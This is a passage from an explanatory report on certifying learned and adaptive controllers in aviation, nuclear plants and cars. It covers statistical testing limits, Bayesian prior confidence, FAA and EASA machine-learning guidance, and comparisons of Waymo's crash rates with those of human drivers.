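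For the aircraft above its floor, the critical part of the simulator is its model of rare winds. Suppose the controller fails in any downdraught above 5 m/s. The team fits a normal distribution to the strongest downdraught in each recorded hour and gets a mean of 2 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Under this distribution, a downdraught above 5 m/s occurs about once in a billion hours, so the simulation gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

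Suppose the real wind follows the curve only up to 3.5 m/s, and that beyond this point the probability falls more slowly, by a factor of ten for every further 0.5 m/s. The real failure rate is then about one in 740,000 hours, more than a thousand times the simulated one. The team could hardly have noticed this in its recordings, because downdraughts above 3.5 m/s occur only about once in 740 hours, and it has 598 hours of recordings. Simulating more hours would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

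Testers of self-driving cars often concentrate on dangerous scenarios instead of simulating ordinary driving. This finds faults faster, but to estimate a failure rate, testers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on real roads. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) states that fundamental questions remain about when such testing may stop.

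Operational records also have gaps. When a safety monitor overrides a command, the effect the command would have had is never observed, so assessors have to reconstruct it with a model. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also consider logs that count a monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. They find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

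### Prior confidence that there are no faults

Commercial aircraft do reach very high levels of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, besides testing, engineers examine the design and its construction to gain confidence that it contains no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) similarly describes certification as evidence that faults are rare, which implies a low probability of failure.

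Conservative Bayesian inference combines this confidence with a test. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has no faults and so never fails. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n failure-free hours, the probability of a failure in the next kn hours is

(1 − p)(e^(−λn) − e^(−(1 + k)λn)) / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λn))

The method is conservative because the assessor uses the value of λ that makes this probability largest instead of guessing one. This worst case is an intermediate λ, because a system with a high λ would probably have failed the test, and one with a very low λ will probably not fail soon.

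If p = 95%, the test lasts 10,000 hours, and the planned operation lasts 100,000 hours, the worst λ is about one failure in 41,000 hours. A system with that failure rate passes the test with probability 78%, so there is still a 4.0% chance that a system that has passed is this bad. Such a system would fail during the planned operation with probability 91%, which makes the overall risk of failure 4.0% × 91% = 3.6%. This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that, with 95% prior confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely.

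*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how the multiple depends on the prior. The table gives its results for a 95% probability of no failure.

| Prior probability of no faults | Further hours that each failure-free hour supports |
|---|---|
| 93% | 10 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 7% | 0.04 |

The test contributes less than the factor of ten suggests. With 95% prior confidence, the risk of a failure is at most 5% over any period, even without a test. The 10,000 hours of testing reduce this to 3.6% for the next 100,000 hours and to 1.3% for the next 10,000. Most of the assurance therefore comes from the prior, as Bishop and colleagues also say of long predictions. If well founded, 95% confidence in the design would still be enough to match a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which gave the fleet of 1,000 aircraft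 a 10% chance of a failure.

Prior confidence helps less when the claim is about the failure rate itself. Bishop and colleagues give the example of showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. This takes 275 million miles without a fatality if there is no prior confidence, and still takes 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars are about a hundred times safer than the average driver.

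A figure like 95% is also hard to justify. Developers had verified the Ariane 5 rocket's control software at great expense, but the software destroyed the rocket on its first flight. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting statistics on how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false. Such statistics would be the natural basis for the prior.

### Bootstrapping

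Bootstrapping uses each period of safe operation to justify a longer one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new system will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, when few aircraft have it. With strong prior confidence, a test of 10,000 hours is enough to start. If the first year passes without a failure, the record of 110,000 hours justifies another 1.1 million. Each stage multiplies the record by 11, so five stages take it from 10,000 hours to 1.6 billion. The risks of the stages add up to at most 5%, because a system without faults won't fail in any of them.

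A growing fleet uses up its permitted hours faster. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if each hour of safe operation supports five more, a year supports five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half for a steadily growing one. If production then quadruples after five years, the period of sufficient confidence drops from 7.2 years to 4.5.

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. It also requires that no failures occur, because a single failure would prove that the system has a fault and reduce p to zero.

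Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping from test exposure alone puts the public at undue risk. Without prior confidence in the system, the formula t₀/(t₀ + t) gives only a 9% chance of running another 100,000 hours without failure after 10,000 failure-free hours, so the first year of service continues the test with passengers on board.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him about bootstrapping from tests alone, and report that he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. His own summary of a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), is harsher and also rejects arguments that a system is "probably perfect". He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead, which is the structured argument and evidence that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users bear a higher risk than later ones,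 but consider this acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable. They and he therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can justify the prior confidence.

### A controller that engineers cannot inspect

A learned controller lacks the usual source of the prior. Engineers can trace conventional software to its requirements, but they cannot do the same with a network's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby judge a network's inner workings too opaque to understand well enough for strong confidence. Bishop and colleagues find a failure probability of zero plausible for a simple safety monitor, but generally not for control functions that depend heavily on machine learning.

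Suppose a team nevertheless believes there is a 50% chance that its network has no dangerous faults. Each failure-free hour then supports only 12 more minutes of operation, and going from 10,000 hours to a billion takes 63 stages instead of five. The total risk across those stages could be as high as 50%.

The team could make the weaker claim that the failure rate is probably below some small limit, rather than zero. Bishop and colleagues show that if the limit is one failure in a thousand uses, the method will never predict a lower rate, even after a billion uses without a failure. To justify a lower figure, the team needs other evidence.

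If a network is retrained, the old network's record counts for the new one only if the team can show that the change has not made it less safe. For a network, this is as hard as justifying the prior. If the controller learns in flight, its failure rate may also change over time, but all the formulas in this section assume a constant rate. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure probability varies over time would need more testing than one with a constant probability.

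Strong prior confidence is easier to justify for the safety filter described earlier, because an engineer can check its one-line rule and its code without inspecting the network. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, inspecting the filter's software cannot confirm that no downdraught exceeds 5 m/s.

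## What do the certification rules for manned aircraft ask for?

The certification rules for airliners limit how likely dangerous failures may be and do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but they do not require a proof that the aircraft can never leave its safe states. Software must also go through a development process whose rigour depends on the harm the software could do. This process is the main obstacle for learned controllers because it assumes that people wrote the software from requirements.

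### The rule on failures

The central rule is 25.1309 in both the American regulations (14 CFR) and the European certification specifications (CS-25). It applies to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever their cause, such as "the aircraft descends below its minimum altitude on approach and the crew gets no warning". A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Less severe conditions have looser limits.

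| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | Around 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Around 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Around 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
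| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | No comparable limit | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The probabilities come from the regulators' guidance on the rule, which also explains the figure of 10⁻⁹. Airliners used to have about one serious accident in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each.

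The ban on single failures involves no probability. Suppose a valve fails once in 10¹² hours, but the aircraft crashes if it does. The valve easily meets the numerical target, and the design is still unacceptable. This is a worst-case requirement, with the set of all single failures as its uncertainty set. (The rule has a few exceptions, such as certain jams in the flight controls, which other rules cover.)

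Failure probabilities matter when a catastrophe requires two failures. Suppose two computers can each keep the aircraft above its floor, and the hardware of each fails at random at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. On a two-hour flight, the probability that both fail is (4 × 10⁻⁵)², or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. This averages 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, just inside the target.

The result is much worse if a failure can stay hidden. Suppose the second computer is a backup that mechanics check only every 100 hours. On average, it will be broken 0.1% of the time without anyone knowing, so the pair will fail about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, twenty times the target. In 2024 the FAA added explicit limits on hidden failures to its version of the rule. The European version already had such limits.

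### Why software has no failure rate

These probabilities apply to failure conditions, and engineers calculate them from random hardware faults. The letters describe how rigorously a team must develop the software, so level A does not require software to fail less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that American and European regulators both accept, states that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate.

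Engineers can use experience with similar parts to estimate how often hardware fails, but no feasible test could show that a software error takes effect less than once in a billion hours. The guidance on 25.1309 therefore distinguishes errors from failures and deals with errors through rigorous development.

The figure of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the two computers thus leaves out the possibility that both run the same wrong program. Level A development is supposed to make that possibility negligible, but nobody estimates its probability. Bloomfield and Rushby try to explain why this practice works with the argument about prior confidence described in the previous section.

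Wind is not a failure either, so it falls under another part of 25.1309, which requires equipment to work as intended in the conditions the aircraft is approved for. When the neural network trained on calm-weather recordings lets the aircraft sink through the floor in a 3 m/s downdraught, no component has broken. The fault is a design error if the approved conditions include such downdraughts.

### How the levels work in practice

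A safety assessment determines the level. Engineers list what each function could do wrong, classify the consequences, and work down to individual pieces of hardware and software. A controller that could by itself take the aircraft below the altitude floor on approach would be level A, while one that only suggests a climb rate to the pilot could be much lower.

The design of the whole system can also lower the level of a part. Under ARP4754, the industry guidelines for aircraft systems, if a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, a team may develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. This could help a learned controller paired with a conventional safety filter, but only if the two are independent. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, reports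 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not lower a network's level merely because it is one component of a larger system.

DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Most concern the steps from requirements to code. The team writes high-level requirements, refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code. It then has to show that every requirement can be traced to code and all code to a requirement. The tests also come from the requirements. If some code never runs during these tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

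Higher levels require more thorough tests. For example, a program might command a climb if the height is below 50 metres and the climb rate is below 5 m/s. At level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test with both conditions true is enough. At level B, they must also include a case where the program does not command the climb, so two tests are needed. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests.

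An engineer learns almost nothing about a neural network from these measures. The network's code consists mainly of multiplications and additions, and every input runs nearly all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The network may still behave dangerously at a height and climb rate that nobody tested.

### Why certifiers want repeatable software

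The coverage problem follows from a more basic problem with traceability. Suppose the height controller has to stay above the floor in every vertical wind up to 5 m/s. Engineers can derive the rule u ≥ −0.1z + 5 from this requirement and a line of code from the rule, and a reviewer can check each step. The FAA writes in its 2024 roadmap that the designer of a neural network cannot derive the lower-level requirements, because the network is itself the lowest-level description of what it does. Analyzing how the network might fail is also difficult, since engineers may be unable to identify its abnormal behavior in advance.

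Repeatable tests are easier, at least with a frozen network, but engineers have to test the version that runs on the aircraft. Teams train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on small avionics processors, which can change the outputs slightly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants evidence that the conversion has not degraded the network, and a new analysis whenever the processor or development environment changes.

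A certificate also applies to one approved design. A manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain the network and install the new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance first. Assuring each version is impossible if the controller learns in flight. If 1,000 aircraft each updated their models twice a second, as the small drone in Pan and colleagues' experiment did, the fleet would produce 7.2 million versions an hour. The FAA concludes that for such systems the assurance has to cover the learning process instead of each version.

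EASA's guidance includes data recording for investigations, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. After an accident, investigators want to know why the controller gave the commands it did. If the software is fixed, they can feed the recorded inputs to an identical computer, but if the controller learns, they also need to know what it had learned by that moment. For the set-membership method described earlier, it would be enough to record the two ends of the interval for the steady wind. A neural network that changes in flight would require recording the weights, or everything needed to reconstruct them.

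Pilots also have to know what the automation will do. The FAA roadmap stresses that they need a solid understanding of its modes, normal operation and malfunctions. In the earlier example, the learning controller reduced its margin from 60 metres to 30 after two measurements. A pilot who had always seen the aircraft level off at 60 metres might mistake the lower descent for a malfunction and pull up.

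Most of these reasons concern determinism in the avionics sense, not worst-case guarantees. A controller that learns in flight may have a worst-case guarantee but no single approved version. Of these reasons, traceability favours worst-case guarantees most directly. Engineers can refine the requirement "stay above the floor in every wind up to 5 m/s" into code, but "fail on at most 1% of flights like these" does not specify what the controller must do at any particular height.

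### The FAA's plans

The FAA has separate plans for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It expects the existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they require only that a system performs its function and that the effects of failures are acceptable. But it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate, mainly because of traceability. Its page on machine learning, *Technical Discipline*, states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

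The FAA is exploring with NASA a framework called the Overarching Properties as a possible replacement for traceability. Under this framework, a developer argues that the description of the intended behavior is right (intent), that the system does what the description requires (correctness), and that anything else it does has no unacceptable effect (innocuity). The FAA regards innocuity as the hardest to show for AI. A conventional program does little beyond what its developers asked for, whereas a trained network produces an output for every possible input, including those its designers never considered.

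The FAA calls safety assurance for AI that keeps learning "a lower priority" and says more research must come first. In 2024 it thought that methods for highly critical learned systems might be ready between 2027 and 2029. It expected work on systems that keep learning to remain at the earliest research stage for more than three years. New regulations may also be necessary, for instance to require continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification.

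For now, the FAA wants companies to start with functions that can do little harm. It suggests that level D may be enough for small-drone systems that could cause loss of control. On an airliner, loss of control would normally be catastrophic and require level A. The public accepts less risk on an airliner, since passengers on a scheduled flight expect more protection than the operator of a small drone.

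The FAA's first agreement on a neural network, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, followed this approach. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. A bad recommendation would do little harm because the pilot chooses the altitude, so the function was level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded this in an issue paper, the FAA's usual instrument for questions that existing guidance does not cover.

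The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the present certification system, but it gives little help with the height controller. A wrong altitude recommendation may make the flight burn more fuel, or the pilot may ignore it, but a wrong climb command near the floor could destroy the aircraft before anyone reacts.

The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents on machine learning for the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA said in later meetings with industry that it wants to know, among other things, the precision and expected error of a trained model, the statistical confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also wants to know whether the data cover all valid inputs and how the model behaves outside the conditions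 it was designed for. Companies would write requirements in these terms and show that the installed system meets them.

This approach depends less on the development process than DO-178C does. It also has the problems described in the earlier sections, because an expected error or a confidence level is only as reliable as the data used to estimate it.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA has concentrated on general rules, while the FAA has worked mostly through individual projects. EASA sorts AI systems by the role of the human user. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) lists four levels. Level 0 is background analysis with no link to decisions, level 1 is assistance to a person, level 2 is automatic decisions under human oversight, and level 3 is operation with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A learned height controller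 that a pilot supervises and can override would be AI level 2, and its software could still be assurance level A.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to its page for the proposal, EASA wants detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that implement the European Union's AI Act in aviation and maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers AI levels 1 and 2, including AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, where a model finds patterns in data without known answers. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, will follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

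The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management.

The technical basis for these rules is a series of concept papers. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the terms of reference for the rulemaking, names Issue 02 of the agency's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, as the starting point. Issue 02 is not binding, but companies may use it in certification projects until rules exist. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which means systematic evidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on new inputs.

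Learning assurance moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe objectives for complete and accurate data and for independent test sets. Developers must also record how they produced each version of the model. One objective calls for quantified bounds on how well the model generalises to new inputs. The scenario and PAC-Bayes bounds explained earlier are natural candidates. EASA therefore asks for statistical evidence about learned systems as well as a controlled development process.

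Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially excluding machine learning at assurance levels A and B, and accepting it elsewhere only if the learning is supervised and takes place offline. A learned height controller at level A is therefore outside the initial policy, whether its guarantee is worst-case or probabilistic.

In June 2026 EASA released a draft of Issue 03, which completes the technical scope EASA planned in its 2023 roadmap. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge) and AI level 3, including operations where no person is present. Comments closed on 12 August.

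Adding reinforcement learning doesn't by itself allow controllers that learn in service. A team can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator, freeze it, and submit it for approval. The announcement does not mention learning in service, and the September conference paper describes AI assurance as including configuration control, meaning control over which version is in use. The paper also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

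According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft's opening chapters, EASA does not expect complete verification either, because a learning system has too many possible inputs for anyone to check its every behavior. Developers should instead define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that it performs well within them. These conditions resemble an uncertainty set, but the tests cover only a sample of them.

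### A standard that stops at level C

Regulators and manufacturers also need a common standard for machine learning, like DO-178C for ordinary software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International has been working on one since 2019. It will appear as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The standard is late. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of the standard's gaps in covering reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

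The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not adapt in operation, and only if the safety assessment assigns them level C or lower. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed even on initial guidance for the higher levels, A and B. The presentation describes the exclusion of models that adapt in operation as a way to limit risk.

Within this scope, the standard adds a stage between the system requirements and the ordinary software process. The team defines what the model must do, collects and checks data, trains the model and verifies it. It then implements the model under DO-178C or the corresponding hardware standard, and tests whether the implementation preserves the model's performance. This implementation stage is conventional because the model is by then a fixed mathematical function, whose implementation can be judged correct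 or incorrect.

In the first half, the old separation between numerical failure rates and lettered software levels becomes difficult to maintain. If a network that recognises runways in camera images misses one in a thousand, a perfect implementation of it will too. These misses are neither random hardware faults nor programming errors, but they have a rate that the safety assessment must take into account. According to the presentation, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is very different from assigning software a level and no failure rate.

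Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard may not be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA objects that the standard focuses on the development process when it should evaluate the model that flies. If the two regulators cannot agree, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice by different methods, which could make many uses of machine learning too expensive.

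### Statistics in automatic landing

Aviation regulators have long accepted statistical evidence about how a controller performs. Airliners have landed automatically since the 1960s, but their touchdown point varies with wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and errors in the radio guidance. The European specifications for all-weather operations therefore limit how often a touchdown may fall outside a defined area.

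For example, the aircraft should touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway at most about once in a million landings. The same limit applies to landings with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. These limits apply when all conditions vary as expected. In a second test, one condition stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary, and the limit for a short landing is one in 100,000.

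The second test combines the two kinds of guarantee by taking the worst case for the tailwind while turbulence and the other conditions remain random. If the manufacturer wants approval for tailwinds up to 10 knots, an average over all tailwinds isn't enough, because good landings in calm air could offset bad ones at 10 knots.

Manufacturers get most of the evidence from simulation and use a smaller number of real landings to check that the simulator is accurate. Without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution, showing a rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes 3.0 million landings with no short touchdown. Modern computers can easily simulate that many. The earlier objection to simulated hours still applies, because the result depends on the model of wind and turbulence. But showing a rate of one in a million takes a thousand times less evidence than showing one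 in a billion, and regulators and manufacturers have decades of experience with these models.

A touchdown outside the area is also not necessarily an accident. An aircraft that lands 50 metres past the start of the runway is still on the runway, and so are wheels 21 metres from the centreline of a runway 45 metres wide. The limit of one in a million therefore applies to a loss of margin. 25.1309 still covers failures of the landing system, and DO-178C still applies to the system's software.

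### ACAS X

In collision avoidance, statistics shaped the controller's decisions as well as the evidence for them. TCAS, the current system on most airliners, warns the crew about another aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers wrote the rules by hand and adjusted them to many scenarios. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move.

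Let s be the situation, which includes the height difference between the two aircraft, their climb rates and the time until they are close together horizontally. For every advisory a, such as "climb" or no advisory at all, the calculation finds the expected cost:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here c is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next situation is s′, and J is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation onwards. A near-collision has a very high cost, and an unnecessary advisory has a small one. The calculation works backwards from the moment the aircraft are closest, and the table stores the results for use in flight.

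This calculation is almost the same as the one that produces the largest safe set in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it averages over what the other aircraft might do instead of assuming the worst case. Assuming the worst case would be of little use here, because air traffic controllers routinely let aircraft pass 1,000 feet (305 metres) apart vertically. An aircraft that suddenly climbed at 10 m/s would close this gap in about 30 seconds. A system that guarded against every such manoeuvre would give advisories in ordinary traffic, and pilots would soon stop trusting them.

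Engineers judge the result by its risk ratio, which is the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. They calculate it over a large set of simulated encounters based on radar recordings. The near-collisions with the system include those it causes as well as those it fails to prevent. The international standard for collision avoidance systems allows a ratio of up to 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system. When both aircraft have one and both crews respond, the limit is 0.04.

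A controller that fails to prevent up to 18% of collisions would be far outside the limits for a catastrophic failure condition if it were the only protection. Collision avoidance is acceptable because it acts only after the flight plan, air traffic control and the crews have failed to keep the aircraft apart, and is meant to reduce a risk that already exists. This argument doesn't apply to a height controller that replaces a reliable conventional autopilot, because it would introduce a new risk.

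EASA may extend this reasoning to other systems. According to mefby, the draft of Issue 03 would let the required assurance level drop by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

ACAS X is also a limited precedent for machine learning. Its table comes from optimisation on a model that engineers wrote and can inspect, although the FAA roadmap describes the system's risk models as the product of machine learning. The table doesn't change in flight. A later section discusses attempts to replace it with a neural network and prove properties of that network.

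### What remains of the claim

Aviation regulators accept probabilistic rather than deterministic guarantees for hardware failures, the effects of wind on automatic landings and the behavior of other aircraft. Some of the fixed limits in the rules are also based on statistics. For example, engineers calculating structural loads must assume gusts of 56 feet per second (17 m/s) at sea level when the aircraft flies at its design cruising speed. The structure must withstand every gust up to that strength, but regulators chose the figure from records of past gusts, and stronger ones can occur.

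In all these cases, the statistics describe things outside the program, such as hardware failures, air movement and pilots' manoeuvres. The software itself responds in a fixed, repeatable way that engineers have checked against requirements. Approving a learned controller means accepting statistics about the program's own logic. Regulators have begun to do this, but only for functions whose errors would do limited harm.

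The claim therefore holds only for critical functions. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and software that could cause one must follow from requirements that people can check. A worst-case theorem fits this system well because it gives engineers such a requirement and a list of assumptions to verify. It does not replace the rest of the process, and no regulator has said that a proof of forward invariance would be enough to approve a learned controller at level A.

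## Do cars, nuclear plants and medical devices ask for the same?

Nuclear regulators ask for much the same as aviation regulators, but car and medical device regulators do not. Self-driving services rely mainly on statistical comparison with human drivers. Makers of automated insulin pumps combine hard dose limits with clinical trials, and the pumps' algorithms may adapt in service.

| | Safety target | Main evidence | Changes in service |
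|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Fixed limits in every prescribed accident, plus a limit on the frequency of core damage | Pessimistic calculations and a probabilistic analysis of the whole plant | Each change needs new analysis and testing |
| Cars | No unreasonable risk, often judged against human drivers | Development standards, tests and crash statistics | Frequent software updates, in the US usually without prior approval |
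| Insulin delivery | Benefits that outweigh the risks | Dose limits and clinical trials | Adaptation to the patient, and updates that the regulator has approved in advance |

### Prescribed accidents in nuclear plants

One accident that a deterministic safety analysis covers is a break in the largest coolant pipe, which lets water escape and the fuel heat up. American rules require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below 1,204°C. In the traditional calculation, analysts assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that radioactive decay produces 20% more heat than the standard value. They also assume the most damaging single failure in the safety systems, such as one of two emergency pumps not starting. This last assumption, called the single-failure criterion, resembles aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures.

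Since 1988 the American rules have also allowed realistic calculations, as long as analysts account for the uncertainty. A common method is to simulate the accident 59 times with randomly chosen values for uncertain quantities such as pump flow. If the hottest run stays below the limit, analysts can be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible outcomes also stay below it. This follows from the counting formula used for the 299 flights, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. The rules still prescribe the accident, and the result depends on the distributions that the analysts chose.

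Which accidents are on the list also depends partly on their probability. British regulators generally expect the list to include faults inside the plant that occur more often than about once in 100,000 years.

The probabilistic analysis covers combinations of failures that the single-failure criterion leaves out. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. The plant meets the single-failure criterion because one generator is enough. But both could fail independently, with probability 0.0004, or from a shared cause such as contaminated fuel, with probability 0.001. The plant would therefore lose all power about 7 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, mostly because of the shared cause.

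Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences. International guidance sets a target of at most one case of severe core damage in 10,000 years for an existing reactor and one in 100,000 years for a new one. The target for new reactors is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, close to aviation's number, but it covers all causes combined, while aviation's applies to each failure condition separately.

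### Monitors for AI in nuclear plants

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes three kinds of monitor for an AI component. Environment monitors check that the inputs are within the component's design range. Health monitors check for internal signs of uncertainty, and behaviour monitors restrict the outputs.

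Adelard has doubts about the first two. A program that recognises unfamiliar camera images has to learn from the same training data as the AI, so it is about as hard to assure. Adelard also warns against treating an AI's "confidence value" as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

Restricting the outputs is more promising if engineers can show that every permitted output is safe. Suppose an AI adjusts a coolant flow, and a conventional device keeps the flow between 90% and 110% of normal. If the whole range is safe, the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI. However, the AI can't use a better setting outside the range. Adelard also notes that a random number generator with the same limits would be just as safe. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the operator must also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller.

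For more complicated tasks, engineers may be unable to describe the safe outputs. Adelard therefore expects fully autonomous AI to be restricted to uses with no safety significance, or to cases where external constraints limit what it can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

Adelard considers continuous learning infeasible to assure in most cases, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Even an ordinary update requires extensive retesting, because retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change.

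### Standards for cars

The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware faults and software bugs. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the driver could control it. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, unlike in aviation. At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times looser than aviation's. For software, the standard prescribes a development process instead of a target failure rate, as in aviation.

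*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car can meet this standard and still crash into everything because its software makes bad decisions. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a camera mistakes a shadow for a lorry and the car brakes hard.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) analyses an example emergency braking system with a statistical target. Unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This comparison is cautious because not every unintended braking leads to a collision.

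The target can also be tested. In the American cities where the self-driving company Waymo operates, human drivers rear-end another car about 0.43 times per million miles, counting only police-reported two-vehicle crashes. Showing with 95% confidence that unintended braking is rarer than that takes about 7 million miles of driving without any unintended braking. Two hundred test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover that distance in a year.

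ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim of "absence of unreasonable risk". It covers hardware errors, systematic mistakes and outputs that are not good enough, such as when a network misses some pedestrians. A draft from August 2024 has clauses on data, metrics and thresholds, and architectural measures. The standard doesn't go into detail about particular methods such as deep neural networks.

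### Comparison with human drivers

The figure of 0.43 comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which is 0.32 times the human rate per mile (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

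Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in that period, but this is weak evidence. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

In more recent figures, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 95%, with a range of 85% to 99% by a standard calculation. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

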